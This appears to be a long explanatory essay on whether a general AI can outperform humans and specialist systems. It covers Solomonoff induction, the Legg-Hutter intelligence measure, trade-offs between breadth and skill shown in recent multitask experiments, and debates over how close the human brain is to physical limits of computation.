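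A specialist has no permanent advantage in prediction merely because it is narrow. The car software is ahead of AIXI because its designers gave it knowledge about roads, and they could give AIXI the same maps, driving records and code. AIXI would then predict traffic about as well as the car software, and would still be able to predict other things.

The theorem gives the generalist unlimited computing time, so a real specialist may still win by reaching a good answer much sooner. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend their bound as a goal mainly for systems with far more computing power than the experts those systems compete against.

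The theorem also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, there are sequences of heads and tails on which Solomonoff induction is wrong every time, even though one of two simple rules, always guessing heads or always guessing tails, is right at least half the time. Such sequences are incomputable, and the researchers doubt that they would arise naturally, but they have not yet proved a general bound for this kind of score. Many real tasks don't allow hedging, because a surgeon or a chess player has to choose one action.

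In principle, comparing a learner with Solomonoff induction can show whether there is room for a better algorithm or whether the learner lacks data. For example, image classifiers sometimes label a bird as a water bird because there is water in the background. If Solomonoff induction would avoid this mistake after seeing the same training pictures, a better algorithm could avoid it too, given enough computation. If it would make the same mistake, the pictures don't contain enough information to avoid it, and the learner needs more.

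### A score for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. The *Legg-Hutter measure* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum is over all computable environments μ, *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, though Genewein and colleagues note that a large neural network could beat it on a narrow set of tests.

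The measure puts people and machines on one scale with a known top, so it seems to show how much room there is above human performance, but nobody can calculate anyone's score. The ranking also depends on the programming language that sets the lengths. Suppose agent A earns 1 in a maze and 0 in a market, and agent B earns the reverse. In a language where the maze takes 2 bits and the market 10, A scores 256 times as much as B, and swapping the lengths reverses the result.

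In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed a language, or more exactly a universal machine, under which AIXI is indifferent between all its actions if its lifetime is finite. Under another, AIXI follows an arbitrary fixed policy as long as it expects rewards from that policy that are not too close to zero. If one machine sets AIXI's expectations and another sets the weights in the measure, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

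Prediction is less sensitive to bad starting assumptions than choosing actions is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that prediction works for any choice of universal Turing machine, while AIXI isn't guaranteed to. A predictor sees what happens next whether or not it was right, so the effect of a bad assumption fades. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and AIXI may never try the one that would correct its mistake.

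Hutter's proof that AIXI is on the trade-off frontier also means less than it seems to. When the set includes every computable environment, every agent is on the frontier, even one that never does anything. This is because if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some computable environment rewards only what the first one did and another rewards only what the second one did, so neither agent dominates the other.

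The choice of machine affects prediction through the size of the constants. Each machine can imitate the other using an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's instructions into its own. If the interpreter is a million bits long, the guarantee allows a loss of a million bits. That loss hardly matters over a trillion predictions, but the guarantee is worthless over 1,000 coin flips, where always guessing 50-50 loses only 1,000 bits. For any particular sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two versions of the method can also be as large as we like if we can choose the machines (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

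Ebtekar and colleagues reply that people already share languages, software and records, so they don't start from an arbitrary machine. All of these can go into *q*, and a short pointer can then retrieve them. For someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart, for example, the title completely describes the text. This keeps the constants in their theorem small. It also means that the best achievable performance depends on what information is available, so the theorem doesn't give a single number for comparing people.

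### Can a bounded learner come close?

No computable predictor can do everything that Solomonoff induction does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a version of this in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each outcome is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, but a program generates the sequence, so some other computable predictor gets every outcome right.

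Against Laplace's rule, this recipe produces a sequence that alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails, if tails comes next whenever the rule is at 50-50. The rule's total loss over 1,000 flips is 1,004.7 bits, although a child could predict the pattern. If the processes in people's brains are computable, there must also be sequences that people predict this way, so the proof's limit applies to them as well as to machines.

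*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) restates the argument in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program for a sequence or a predictor. For every predictor, there is a sequence that defeats it and is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. Legg also constructed such predictors that are only slightly more complex than this minimum.

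Powerful predictors must therefore be complex, but the required number of bits is small by modern standards. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, and a one-gigabyte file holds eight billion bits. The bits have to be the right ones, though, and mathematical proof won't help much in finding them. Legg showed that once *n* passes some threshold, which he put at around 1,000 for reasonable choices, a given consistent system of mathematics can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. He concluded that work on very general predictors would have to be mainly experimental. His result doesn't relate *n* to the human brain.

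Computing time is a much bigger obstacle. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to generate. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose generating program takes at most 2ⁿ steps to output the first *n* symbols, once *n* is large enough. This must include every sequence we could practically compute. But after *n* observations, his predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. For 100 observations that is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

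Practical systems have to take shortcuts, and it is hard to tell how much of the ideal they preserve. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and time limit. Calling a language model an approximation to it is therefore no evidence that the model is powerful. Every approximation also loses the ideal's universal guarantee, so designers still have to work out which biases suit the data they expect.

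Experiments provide better evidence that real networks have broadly useful biases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examined which true-or-false functions a neural network computes when its parameters are random, before any training. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. A function's frequency roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, which the researchers estimated with a standard file-compression method. Such a network tends to generalise well wherever the real pattern is also simple in this sense. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but sees it as the discovery of one bias, which researchers still have to match to particular kinds of data.

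Other researchers have trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. Ebtekar and colleagues take the networks' success on new inputs as a sign that they already had a suitable bias, because the counting proof shows that training examples alone don't determine the correct output for any other input. It is still unclear how far this bias extends from simple functions to short programs in general.

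Chollet has since made a different argument, that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimal value, so improving it is like making a ball rounder. Towell quotes Chollet's post and mostly rejects it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Solomonoff induction is roughly such an optimum for turning data into predictions. If people were already close to it, machines could gain little by learning more efficiently from the same data. But the theory doesn't measure how close people are, and the optimum assumes computing power that neither people nor machines have.

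So the theory permits a learner that is far better than people across most real tasks, in exchange for a small loss on tasks that hardly ever occur. It doesn't show that anyone can build one with finite computing power. In Yudkowsky's ranking, the only predictor above a human is one that no computer can run, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much of the gap between a human and that predictor a bounded system could close.

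## Do limited resources force a choice between breadth and skill?

With unlimited computing power, a learner can be very broad and lose only a small, fixed amount of accuracy. Real systems have to fit everything they learn into limited memory and computation, so breadth could reduce their accuracy much more. The most serious objections to general AI are based on this limit rather than on the no-free-lunch theorems.

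### The case for a forced choice

In his 2017 essay, Hoel proposed a looser "no free lunch principle" that also covers evolution and engineering, rather than relying on the theorems themselves. According to this principle, adapting an organism or a neural network to do one thing well implicitly handicaps it at something else.

Hoel's main illustration is a "superorganism" that is fitter than every living species in every environment. It would have to tolerate heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argued that nobody could build such a creature, even though we can define it. Similarly, he thought no single brain or network could play perfect Go and also spot two matching pixels in a screen of noise, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor huge numbers.

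The superorganism has to outperform every specialist at its own specialty, which is a much higher standard than outperforming people. A machine that came second to some specialised program at each of a thousand tasks could still be better than every human at all of them. Some of the superorganism's requirements also conflict physically, since nothing the size of an orca can double in number every half hour, but it isn't obvious that playing poker well conflicts with playing Go well in this way.

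Hoel also cited how hard it is to get a network trained on one task to do well on another, and experiments by the AI researcher Julian Togelius in which no program did well across a full range of video games. This evidence is now dated, and in a later note Hoel accepted that single systems do very well at multiple tasks without switching between modules. He also said he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still stands by the principle and doubts that true superintelligence is possible.

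Blake Richards, who studies neuroscience and AI at McGill University, made a more cautious argument in a 2022 interview. He cited the theorem but granted that it proves nothing about the much smaller set of tasks people care about, and that a machine might be somewhat more general than a person. But he expected designers to have to choose which tasks a system should favor, and he doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a family visit.

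Richards based this on how networks behave in practice. Training on language helps with many other language tasks, but he had seen no convincing demonstration that it helps with everything. He pointed to Gato, a DeepMind network from 2022 that played Atari games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm. He read the results as showing that Gato gained more from training data in the same domain as a new task than from data across all domains.

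One reader replied that this is bound to happen if the number of training examples is fixed, because a system learns more from relevant examples than from irrelevant ones. Another pointed out that if a system can become an expert at X or Y but not both, one with twice the capacity could become an expert at both. Richards's observation was reasonable at the time, but we can't tell from one early network how the tradeoff between breadth and skill changes as systems grow.

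Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv rely more directly on limited resources in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, from February 2026. They argue that a system that puts its finite energy into a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since each task would then get almost none. They also cite *negative transfer*, in which training on one task worsens performance on another. This can happen when tasks compete for space in a network or push its parameters in opposite directions. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein structures. They expect that an AI that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would be worse at predicting the structures than a specialist.

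The energy argument depends heavily on there being infinitely many tasks. Dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each, but if there are only a thousand, a thousandth of the energy may be plenty for each. The argument also assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others.

Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for a generalist that contains specialists, for example by sending each question to a dedicated part of the network. This makes their prediction hard to test, because if one system were superb at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry, they could say it had specialised internally.

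They propose building AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. So they expect superhuman specialists, but object to the idea that one system should do everything.

### What does it mean to be able to learn anything?

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes an earlier public argument about generality, in December 2025, between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to us. One of his examples was that people play chess badly compared with computers.

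Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" because a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind today's AI approximately meet this standard.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, and that even the chess player Magnus Carlsen may not be strictly optimal, because his memory and time are limited. In their paper two months later, LeCun and his co-authors granted for the sake of argument that brains can approximately carry out any computation, but argued that people with finite memory, time and attention can still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

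These positions are compatible because Hassabis was describing what a system could learn without practical limits, while LeCun was describing what it can do within them.

A system that can learn anything computable isn't necessarily efficient. A person with enough pencils and paper can carry out any computer program by hand. But multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes a billion multiplications by the standard method. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person who never slept would need about 317 years, while a laptop needs less than a second. Both could eventually compute the same things, but the laptop is billions of times faster. So neither Hassabis's point nor LeCun's establishes whether machines will surpass people.

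### A frontier with numbers

The earlier quarter-circle example kept the resource budget fixed. To see how a trade-off changes as the budget grows, suppose a system divides a budget of capacity (memory, computation and training combined) between two tasks. If it gives a task *c* units, it scores *c*/(*c* + 1) on that task. The score is 0 with no capacity and 0.50 with one unit, and it approaches 1 as capacity grows but never reaches it.

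| System | Capacity on each task | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generalist | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small specialist | 2 and 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Large generalist | 10 and 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Large specialist | 20 and 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

A score of *s* takes *s*/(1 − *s*) units of capacity. If *a* and *b* are the scores on the two tasks, the trade-off frontier for a budget *B* is therefore

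*a*/(1 − *a*) + *b*/(1 − *b*) = *B*.

Every system in the table is on the frontier for its own budget. The large generalist still dominates the small generalist, and it beats the small specialist at the specialist's own task. It scores only 0.04 below the large specialist on task A.

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the large system has ten times as much usable capacity. If machines could never use more capacity than a brain has, the bottom half of the table wouldn't apply.

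The specialist's lead is small because of diminishing returns. The first ten units take a task from 0 to 0.91, and the next ten add only 0.04. If each task were instead all-or-nothing and needed 15 units, limited resources would force a choice. A budget of 20 would be enough for either task but not both, and an even split would achieve nothing.

The number of tasks matters too. If the large system divides its 20 units evenly among *n* tasks, it still beats a small generalist that divides 2 units among the same tasks. But it beats a small specialist, which puts both units into one task, only if *n* is less than ten. Human experts are specialists, so a machine would need more than 1,000 times the capacity of one expert to beat the best expert in each of 1,000 occupations, if nothing it learned for one occupation helped with another. It would only need more capacity than a single person to beat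 that person at all 1,000.

Finally, the table's scores apply only if the tasks neither help nor harm each other. If interference wasted 80% of the large generalist's capacity, each task would have 2 units left, and the generalist would only match the small specialist. If 8 of its 20 units were useful for both tasks and it split the other 12, each task would have 14 units and the scores would rise to 0.93. If all 20 units were useful for both, the generalist would do both tasks as well as the large specialist does one.

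### Do tasks compete or help one another?

Experiments show both effects. Negative transfer is easy to find in networks of a fixed size. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict how Atari games respond to a player's moves. A network trained on 26 games made larger errors than a network of the same size trained on only one of them. The researchers attribute this to the generalist having to spread its parameters over 26 unrelated games. But making the 26-game network bigger never hurt its performance.

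*MoEMB* (2026) measured how much performance three models lost when trained on a wider range of tasks. These models turn images and text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find items with similar meanings. For each base model, the researchers trained one specialist on image classification, another on image retrieval, and a generalist on the full mixture of tasks. The table gives average scores for the classification and retrieval tasks.

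| Base model | Specialists | Generalist | Specialists' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 70.5 | 68.6 | 1.9 |
| 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion active at a time | 66.9 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

The 9-billion-parameter generalist beat the 2-billion-parameter specialists on both groups of tasks, by 61.3 to 60.7 and by 75.8 to 73.1. It lost on both to specialists of its own size, which scored 63.5 and 77.5. The two-task example showed the same pattern. The researchers found little sign that the tasks pushed the network in opposite directions, and attribute the generalists' losses mainly to limited capacity. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, especially as the third has a different design.

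Shared structure can have the opposite effect. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) extends a standard result in learning theory to several related tasks. The result limits how far a learner's error on new data can differ from its error on the data it learned from, and the limit tightens with more data. With *n* related tasks, the limit shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so 16 tasks reduce it to about a quarter. The guarantee covers average error across tasks from a common source, so it doesn't imply that every task benefits or that learning one task helps with an unrelated one.

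*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in improving robot controllers through trial and error. Controllers trained on a single task did slightly better on average than those trained on many. But one training run over 16 tasks produced about as much improvement as 16 separate runs, with 2.9 times fewer training steps. When training time is the scarce resource, training on many tasks together may therefore be the more efficient way to reach a given level of skill.

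### When a generalist can match every specialist

With enough capacity, a generalist may not have to give up anything. Dalla Riva (2026) proves a theorem about this in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. The paper treats a language model as sorting situations into groups and making the same predictions for every situation in a group. If a group mixes two situations that a task requires the model to tell apart, the model does worse on that task than it could have, and the difference is its excess loss.

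By the theorem, a generalist with no excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks has none on any individual task, so no specialist can beat it. This is because excess loss is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero on every task. A specialist that ignores a distinction needed for another task must have excess loss on that task.

Breadth and skill conflict only when a system can't store all the distinctions its tasks require. Suppose one task depends only on whether tomorrow will be wet or dry, and another only on whether it will be warm or cold. If the four combinations are equally likely, a specialist in either task needs to keep one bit of information. A generalist that keeps two bits can match both specialists, but if it can keep only one, it must do worse than at least one of them.

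The theorem assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the information it keeps. It doesn't show that training will find such a model. Dalla Riva tested the underlying theory only on very small language models, and nobody knows how much capacity a model would need to reach the threshold in a subject like research mathematics.

*Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) compares specialists and generalists when capacity is scarce. In the paper's model, a system can keep only *R* bits about each input. A specialist spends all its bits on certain features, while a generalist spreads them evenly over every feature. If the specialist's features are more relevant than average but leave out something that matters, the specialist has the lower average loss when *R* is small, and the generalist does when *R* is large.

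In a simple case with two features, one task depends on the first feature and has 80% of the weight, and another depends on the second and has 20%. A feature that gets *r* bits has a remaining uncertainty of *K* = 2^(−2*r*), and the loss on its task is ½ log₂(1 + *K*). The specialist gives all its bits to the first feature.

| Bits kept | Specialist's average loss | Generalist's average loss |
|---|---|---|
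| 1 | 0.229 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.044 |

The specialist's average can't fall below 0.1, because it learns nothing about the second feature. It remains better at the first task however many bits there are, but its lead eventually becomes too small to make up for its worse performance on the second. Stiles and Wornell found similar crossovers in experiments with photographs of faces. Their budget is the amount of information kept about each input, so the result can't be converted directly into a network size.

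### General models against specialists in mathematics, code and science

Specialised training still has clear advantages. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compared two ways of training a language model to imitate an existing one with eight billion parameters. Both used a total of 20 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A generalist trained on a mixture of subjects scored 37% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model made by training four specialists and merging their parameters scored 54%, and was also better at writing code. The researchers think the generalist got too few updates on the data that mattered for these tests.

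The merged model is a generalist, since one network covers all four areas. So the experiment supports specialisation during training, but it doesn't show that the finished system has to be narrow.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, both built from the same seven-billion-parameter model, without further training. The researchers calculated each layer of the combined network by solving a set of linear equations. On five mathematics tests and two coding tests, the combined model kept most, but not all, of what each specialist had gained, and its average score was higher than either specialist's.

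Breadth can also be a good foundation for specialising. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) used five specialists made from one model that handles images and text. Each was best in its own area but worse than others elsewhere. The two strongest overall, which specialise in reading text in images and operating computer screens, had first trained on several areas.

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) trained specialist models in chemistry and physics on questions and answers, then used the specialists' reasoning to teach another model. Both the specialists and the models they taught did much better on their target tasks than the original eight-billion-parameter model. The researchers concluded that this uses parameters much more efficiently than building a larger generalist. This comparison of ways to use limited parameters fits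 the two-task example, where a specialist gets more from the same capacity.

Purpose-built methods don't always outperform general ones on the tasks they were designed for. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested ways of arranging 24 image-recognition calculations on a chip. Each arrangement's score was the energy it used multiplied by the time it took, so lower was better. DOSA, a method designed for this kind of problem, averaged 80.2, while an agent running on a general-purpose language model averaged 43.1.

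The paper is mainly about a market in which AI agents compete for work. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents earn money when the work succeeds. The richest agents produce modified copies of themselves, and new agents replace bankrupt ones.

Qi and colleagues ran an experiment on financial research in which each specialist agent could use only one tool. They added a generalist with access to every tool to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists rose briefly around the 11th and 12th of 30 training tasks, then fell back to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to roughly five to eight agents each. The researchers think the specialists developed sharper rules for their own work, while the generalist's instructions became broad and diluted.

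All these agents ran on the same general-purpose model and differed only in their instructions, tools and bids, so the experiment is evidence for dividing up the work, not for replacing general models with narrow ones. The market as a whole had mixed results. On the financial test, it averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for one agent with all the tools. In mathematics, its best run scored 57.0% against the single agent's 51.9%, but its runs averaged 43.9%.

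Dividing work among specialists can lower performance if the underlying model is weak. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) compared a single medical agent with a team of specialists running on the same model. With Ministral 3 14B, the team averaged 44% over six sets of results, and the single agent averaged 51%. With the larger gpt-oss-20b, the team averaged 73% and the single agent 69%. The researchers suggest that a model has to be capable enough to write good instructions for the specialists and coordinate them.

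### How a system can avoid a fixed trade-off

A system can use different parts of its capacity for different tasks. In an approach called *mixture of experts*, a large network uses only a small part of itself at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. In each layer, a router selects 6 of 384 small networks, called experts, and one more expert is always active. The model can therefore store much more than it uses to process any one token.

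Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an acknowledgement that a single set of shared parameters can't do everything well. That may be right, but the specialised parts still belong to one system. If that system outperforms people at both chemistry and law, it matters little in practice that it uses different parameters for each.

A system can also switch methods between tasks. In the two-task example, suppose the large system can store two complete sets of parameters, each with 20 units devoted to one task, and loads whichever set it needs. It would then score 0.95 on both tasks instead of 0.91. But if using the wrong set scores 0, the system has to choose correctly more than about 95.5% of the time to outperform a generalist that uses one set for both tasks.

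Robots can benefit from switching too. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a general robot controller succeeded every time a specialist took over for the critical part of a task. When the researchers instead trained the generalist on ten of the specialist's attempts, it succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jittery movements along with the useful ones, and it had seen few examples of how to recover from mistakes. Better training might close this gap.

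A third way to avoid choosing between breadth and skill is to copy a general model and fine-tune each copy for a different job. Dalla Riva's capacity threshold applies to a model whose parameters stay the same for every task, so it doesn't limit a collection of copies in the same way. Each copy needs only enough capacity for its own job, though someone has to store all the copies and pay for their training.

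A general model might even create specialists as it needs them. *Model of Models* (2026) trained a network that takes a few examples of a task and produces a small network to do it. When the task was to predict points on a wave, the small network's average squared error was 1.84 after one example and 0.0003 after ten. A small network made for one wave and tested on another had an error of about 6, worse than always guessing the average, so the small networks were specialised. But two numbers are enough to describe each of these waves, and most useful tasks are far more complicated.

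Tools achieve something similar without new training. A language model that calls a calculator doesn't have to use its own parameters for long division, and one that calls AlphaFold doesn't have to learn protein folding. It still has to call the tool at the right time and use the answer correctly. Hoel could fairly object that such a collection isn't the integrated system he had in mind. But a laboratory that needs a protein structure can use a correct answer even if more than one network was needed to produce it.

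People also use tools and divide up work, but a machine's skills are easier to copy. Once a specialist model exists, its owner can run a thousand copies with enough chips, while a thousand new surgeons each need years of training.

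## Are human brains close to the limit of what is possible?

A machine with more capacity than a person can outperform people only if better performance is possible. Kelly suspects that there may be little room for improvement, but his essay in The Technium includes no measurement showing that people are at or near the maximum. Proofs about learners in general don't show how close people are to it either, so the evidence has to come from what we know about brains.

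### Why aren't we smarter already?

The best reason to take Kelly's suggestion seriously is that natural selection has worked on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. In 1999, biologists improved the memory of mice by giving them more of one kind of receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Mutation could probably have produced such a small change many times. If it had no drawbacks, we would expect wild mice to have it already.

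Some drawbacks of a better brain are easy to identify. A bigger brain needs a bigger skull at birth, which requires a wider pelvis, and a wider pelvis makes it harder to walk upright. Brains also need a lot of food. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, estimate that the brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and up to 65% in children. They think the danger of food shortages during growth helped keep mammals' brains small.

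Other trade-offs are between mental abilities. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian with an almost limitless memory, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because their expressions kept changing. Del Giudice and Crespi also describe a comparison of London taxi drivers, who have to memorise the city, with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. Part of the hippocampus was larger in the taxi drivers, but they were worse at learning new spatial information.

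Even an ability with no side effects can be harmful in excess. Suppose someone picking berries gets 1 − e^(−*t*) baskets from a bush in *t* minutes, because the easy berries go first, and needs two minutes to walk to the next bush. The harvest per minute is then

(1 − e^(−*t*))/(*t* + 2).

A picker gets the most, 0.222 baskets, by staying about a minute and a half. Leaving after half a minute yields 29% less, and staying for four minutes yields 26% less. A drug that only lengthened attention would therefore help the picker who leaves too early and harm the one who already stays too long. The stimulant modafinil may work a bit like this, since it has tended to help people with low test scores more than people with high ones.

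But a minute and a half is the best stay only for someone who picks at this speed. If the picker were twice as fast, the best stay would fall to just under a minute and the harvest would rise by 30%. Similarly, brains made of neurons may have evolved a very good balance between focus and distraction, but a mind made of faster parts would face the same trade-off and do better at every balance between the two.

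There is direct evidence that evolution has not maximised the brain's performance. Del Giudice and Crespi report that synapses (the junctions between neurons) in the visual system transmit less information than they could. Larger electrical currents would carry the signal more accurately but use more energy, and these synapses appear to maximise the information sent per unit of energy. This efficiency helps an animal that has to find its own food, but a system with a better energy supply could get more accurate vision from a similar design.

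### How near is the brain to the physical limits?

Jacob Cannell makes the most detailed case that brains are hard to improve on, in *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the forum LessWrong. It starts from the *Landauer limit*, the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

*E* = *k*_B *T* ln 2,

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that a switch has to use up to 50 times as much to be reliable, and that most of a brain's energy goes on sending signals along its wiring and combining them at synapses.

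He assumes the brain has a power budget of 10 watts. He estimates that the wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the synapses need about the same again if they do the equivalent of multiplying 8-bit numbers. The total is between a fiftieth and a fifth of the budget. He concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

Cannell also thinks brains are slow because this lets them run a huge memory on little power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, both roughly a million times slower than in a computer chip. The same circuit would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. At 10 megawatts, something the size of a brain would get hotter than the surface of the sun if it could lose heat only by radiation. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*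 replied that water flowing very fast through branching pipes could remove 400 megawatts, though the calculation leaves out the energy needed to pump it.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the main technical reply, disputes the energy figures on three grounds:

- A device can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so the extra energy for reliability need not become heat.
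- Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication because synapses use analogue signals. The physical minimum for a digital one is below 0.32, about 19,000 times less.
- Moving information has no minimum cost. A hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and that hardly anyone is working on reversible computers, which would recover that energy. This is a reasonable position about the next few years of engineering, but it makes the limit a practical one, which can change. When another commenter in the same discussion took him to be arguing that AI can't become extremely superhuman because people are already near the cap, Cannell said he certainly didn't believe that. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could suddenly become vastly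 more capable by rewriting its own code.

Other estimates of the brain's distance from the Landauer limit differ widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts it at a factor of about a million, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts it at 1.26. The second paper gets its low figure by assuming that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and uses 128 bits for each. This gives a minimum of 2.37 watts at body temperature, and the brain actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. If we instead assume 10¹⁵ operations a second and 16 bits for each, the same formula gives a minimum of 47 millionths of a watt, and the brain uses about 63,000 times that. The physics is the same in both cases, but we don't know how to count a brain's operations.

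### The best possible 20-watt computer

If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, the brain could be the best possible 20-watt computer (the usual figure for its total power) and still be far below what a much larger machine can do.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) has a simple way to keep the two ideas apart. It defines the energy cost of intelligence as

Φ = *P*/*I*,

where *P* is a system's power in watts and *I* is its score on some measure of intelligence. A person who scores 1 on 20 watts has a Φ of 20. A machine that scores 5 on 20 megawatts has a Φ of 4 million, so it is 200,000 times less efficient and five times as intelligent. To get a human-scale ceiling out of the efficiency argument, we would have to add that extra power stops raising *I* at about the human score, and nothing in the thermodynamics implies that.

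One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories. Planes are less efficient, but jet fuel is cheap, and a passenger who wants to get from New York to London quickly doesn't care how efficient the plane is.

Electricity is cheap too. Cannell estimated that, if we knew the brain's algorithms, about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) could run 1,000 brain-sized agents for a kilowatt or less each. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using a kilowatt continuously costs about $880 a year. He agreed that a hundredfold disadvantage in energy wouldn't matter much, since human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives brains up to a hundredfold advantage in energy efficiency over AI chips. Even at the top of that range, a 100-megawatt data centre would have the raw computing power of 50,000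 brains.

Comparing power alone can also make the brain seem more efficient than it is. *More than MACs* (2025) objects to comparing the brain's 20 watts with a processor's hundreds of watts without accounting for how much work each does. If a person writes one word a second and a 500-watt processor writes 100, the person's brain uses 20 joules per word and the processor uses 5.

The efficiency argument leaves out the methods a mind has learned, as *Brain Efficiency* acknowledges in a footnote. Someone who only knows how to subtract needs 142,857 subtractions to divide a million by seven, while someone with the same kind of brain who knows long division needs six steps. *Brain Efficiency* also concedes in another footnote that brains are probably very inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

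Some methods may be useless to brains because neurons are slow. Cannell notes that people recognise an object within a tenth of a second to a second, which is time for only 10 to 100 steps in a row. He sees this as a sign that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible. A commenter drew a different lesson from how computers calculate the sine of an angle. A program that must answer in two clock cycles needs a giant table of stored answers, but one with 200 cycles can use a short formula and hardly any memory. Similarly, evolution could never have found an algorithm that needs a million steps in a row, however good it was, because an animal using it would react too slowly to survive.

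Brains look strongest at learning from few examples. Cannell estimates that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, while OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion and was far less capable. He found no sign that brains learn inefficiently, but he compared them mainly with artificial neural networks from around 2021. A commenter noted that both brains and these networks could be orders of magnitude worse than the best possible learner.

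### What evolution was selecting for

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised a test for deciding when to trust evolution's design. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, warn that attempts to improve complex evolved systems often backfire because we understand them so poorly. Anyone who proposes an improvement should therefore explain, in words that *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* quotes, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" *Evolution heuristic* lists three kinds of good answer:

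- **Changed trade-offs.** Conditions now differ from those in which the trait evolved.
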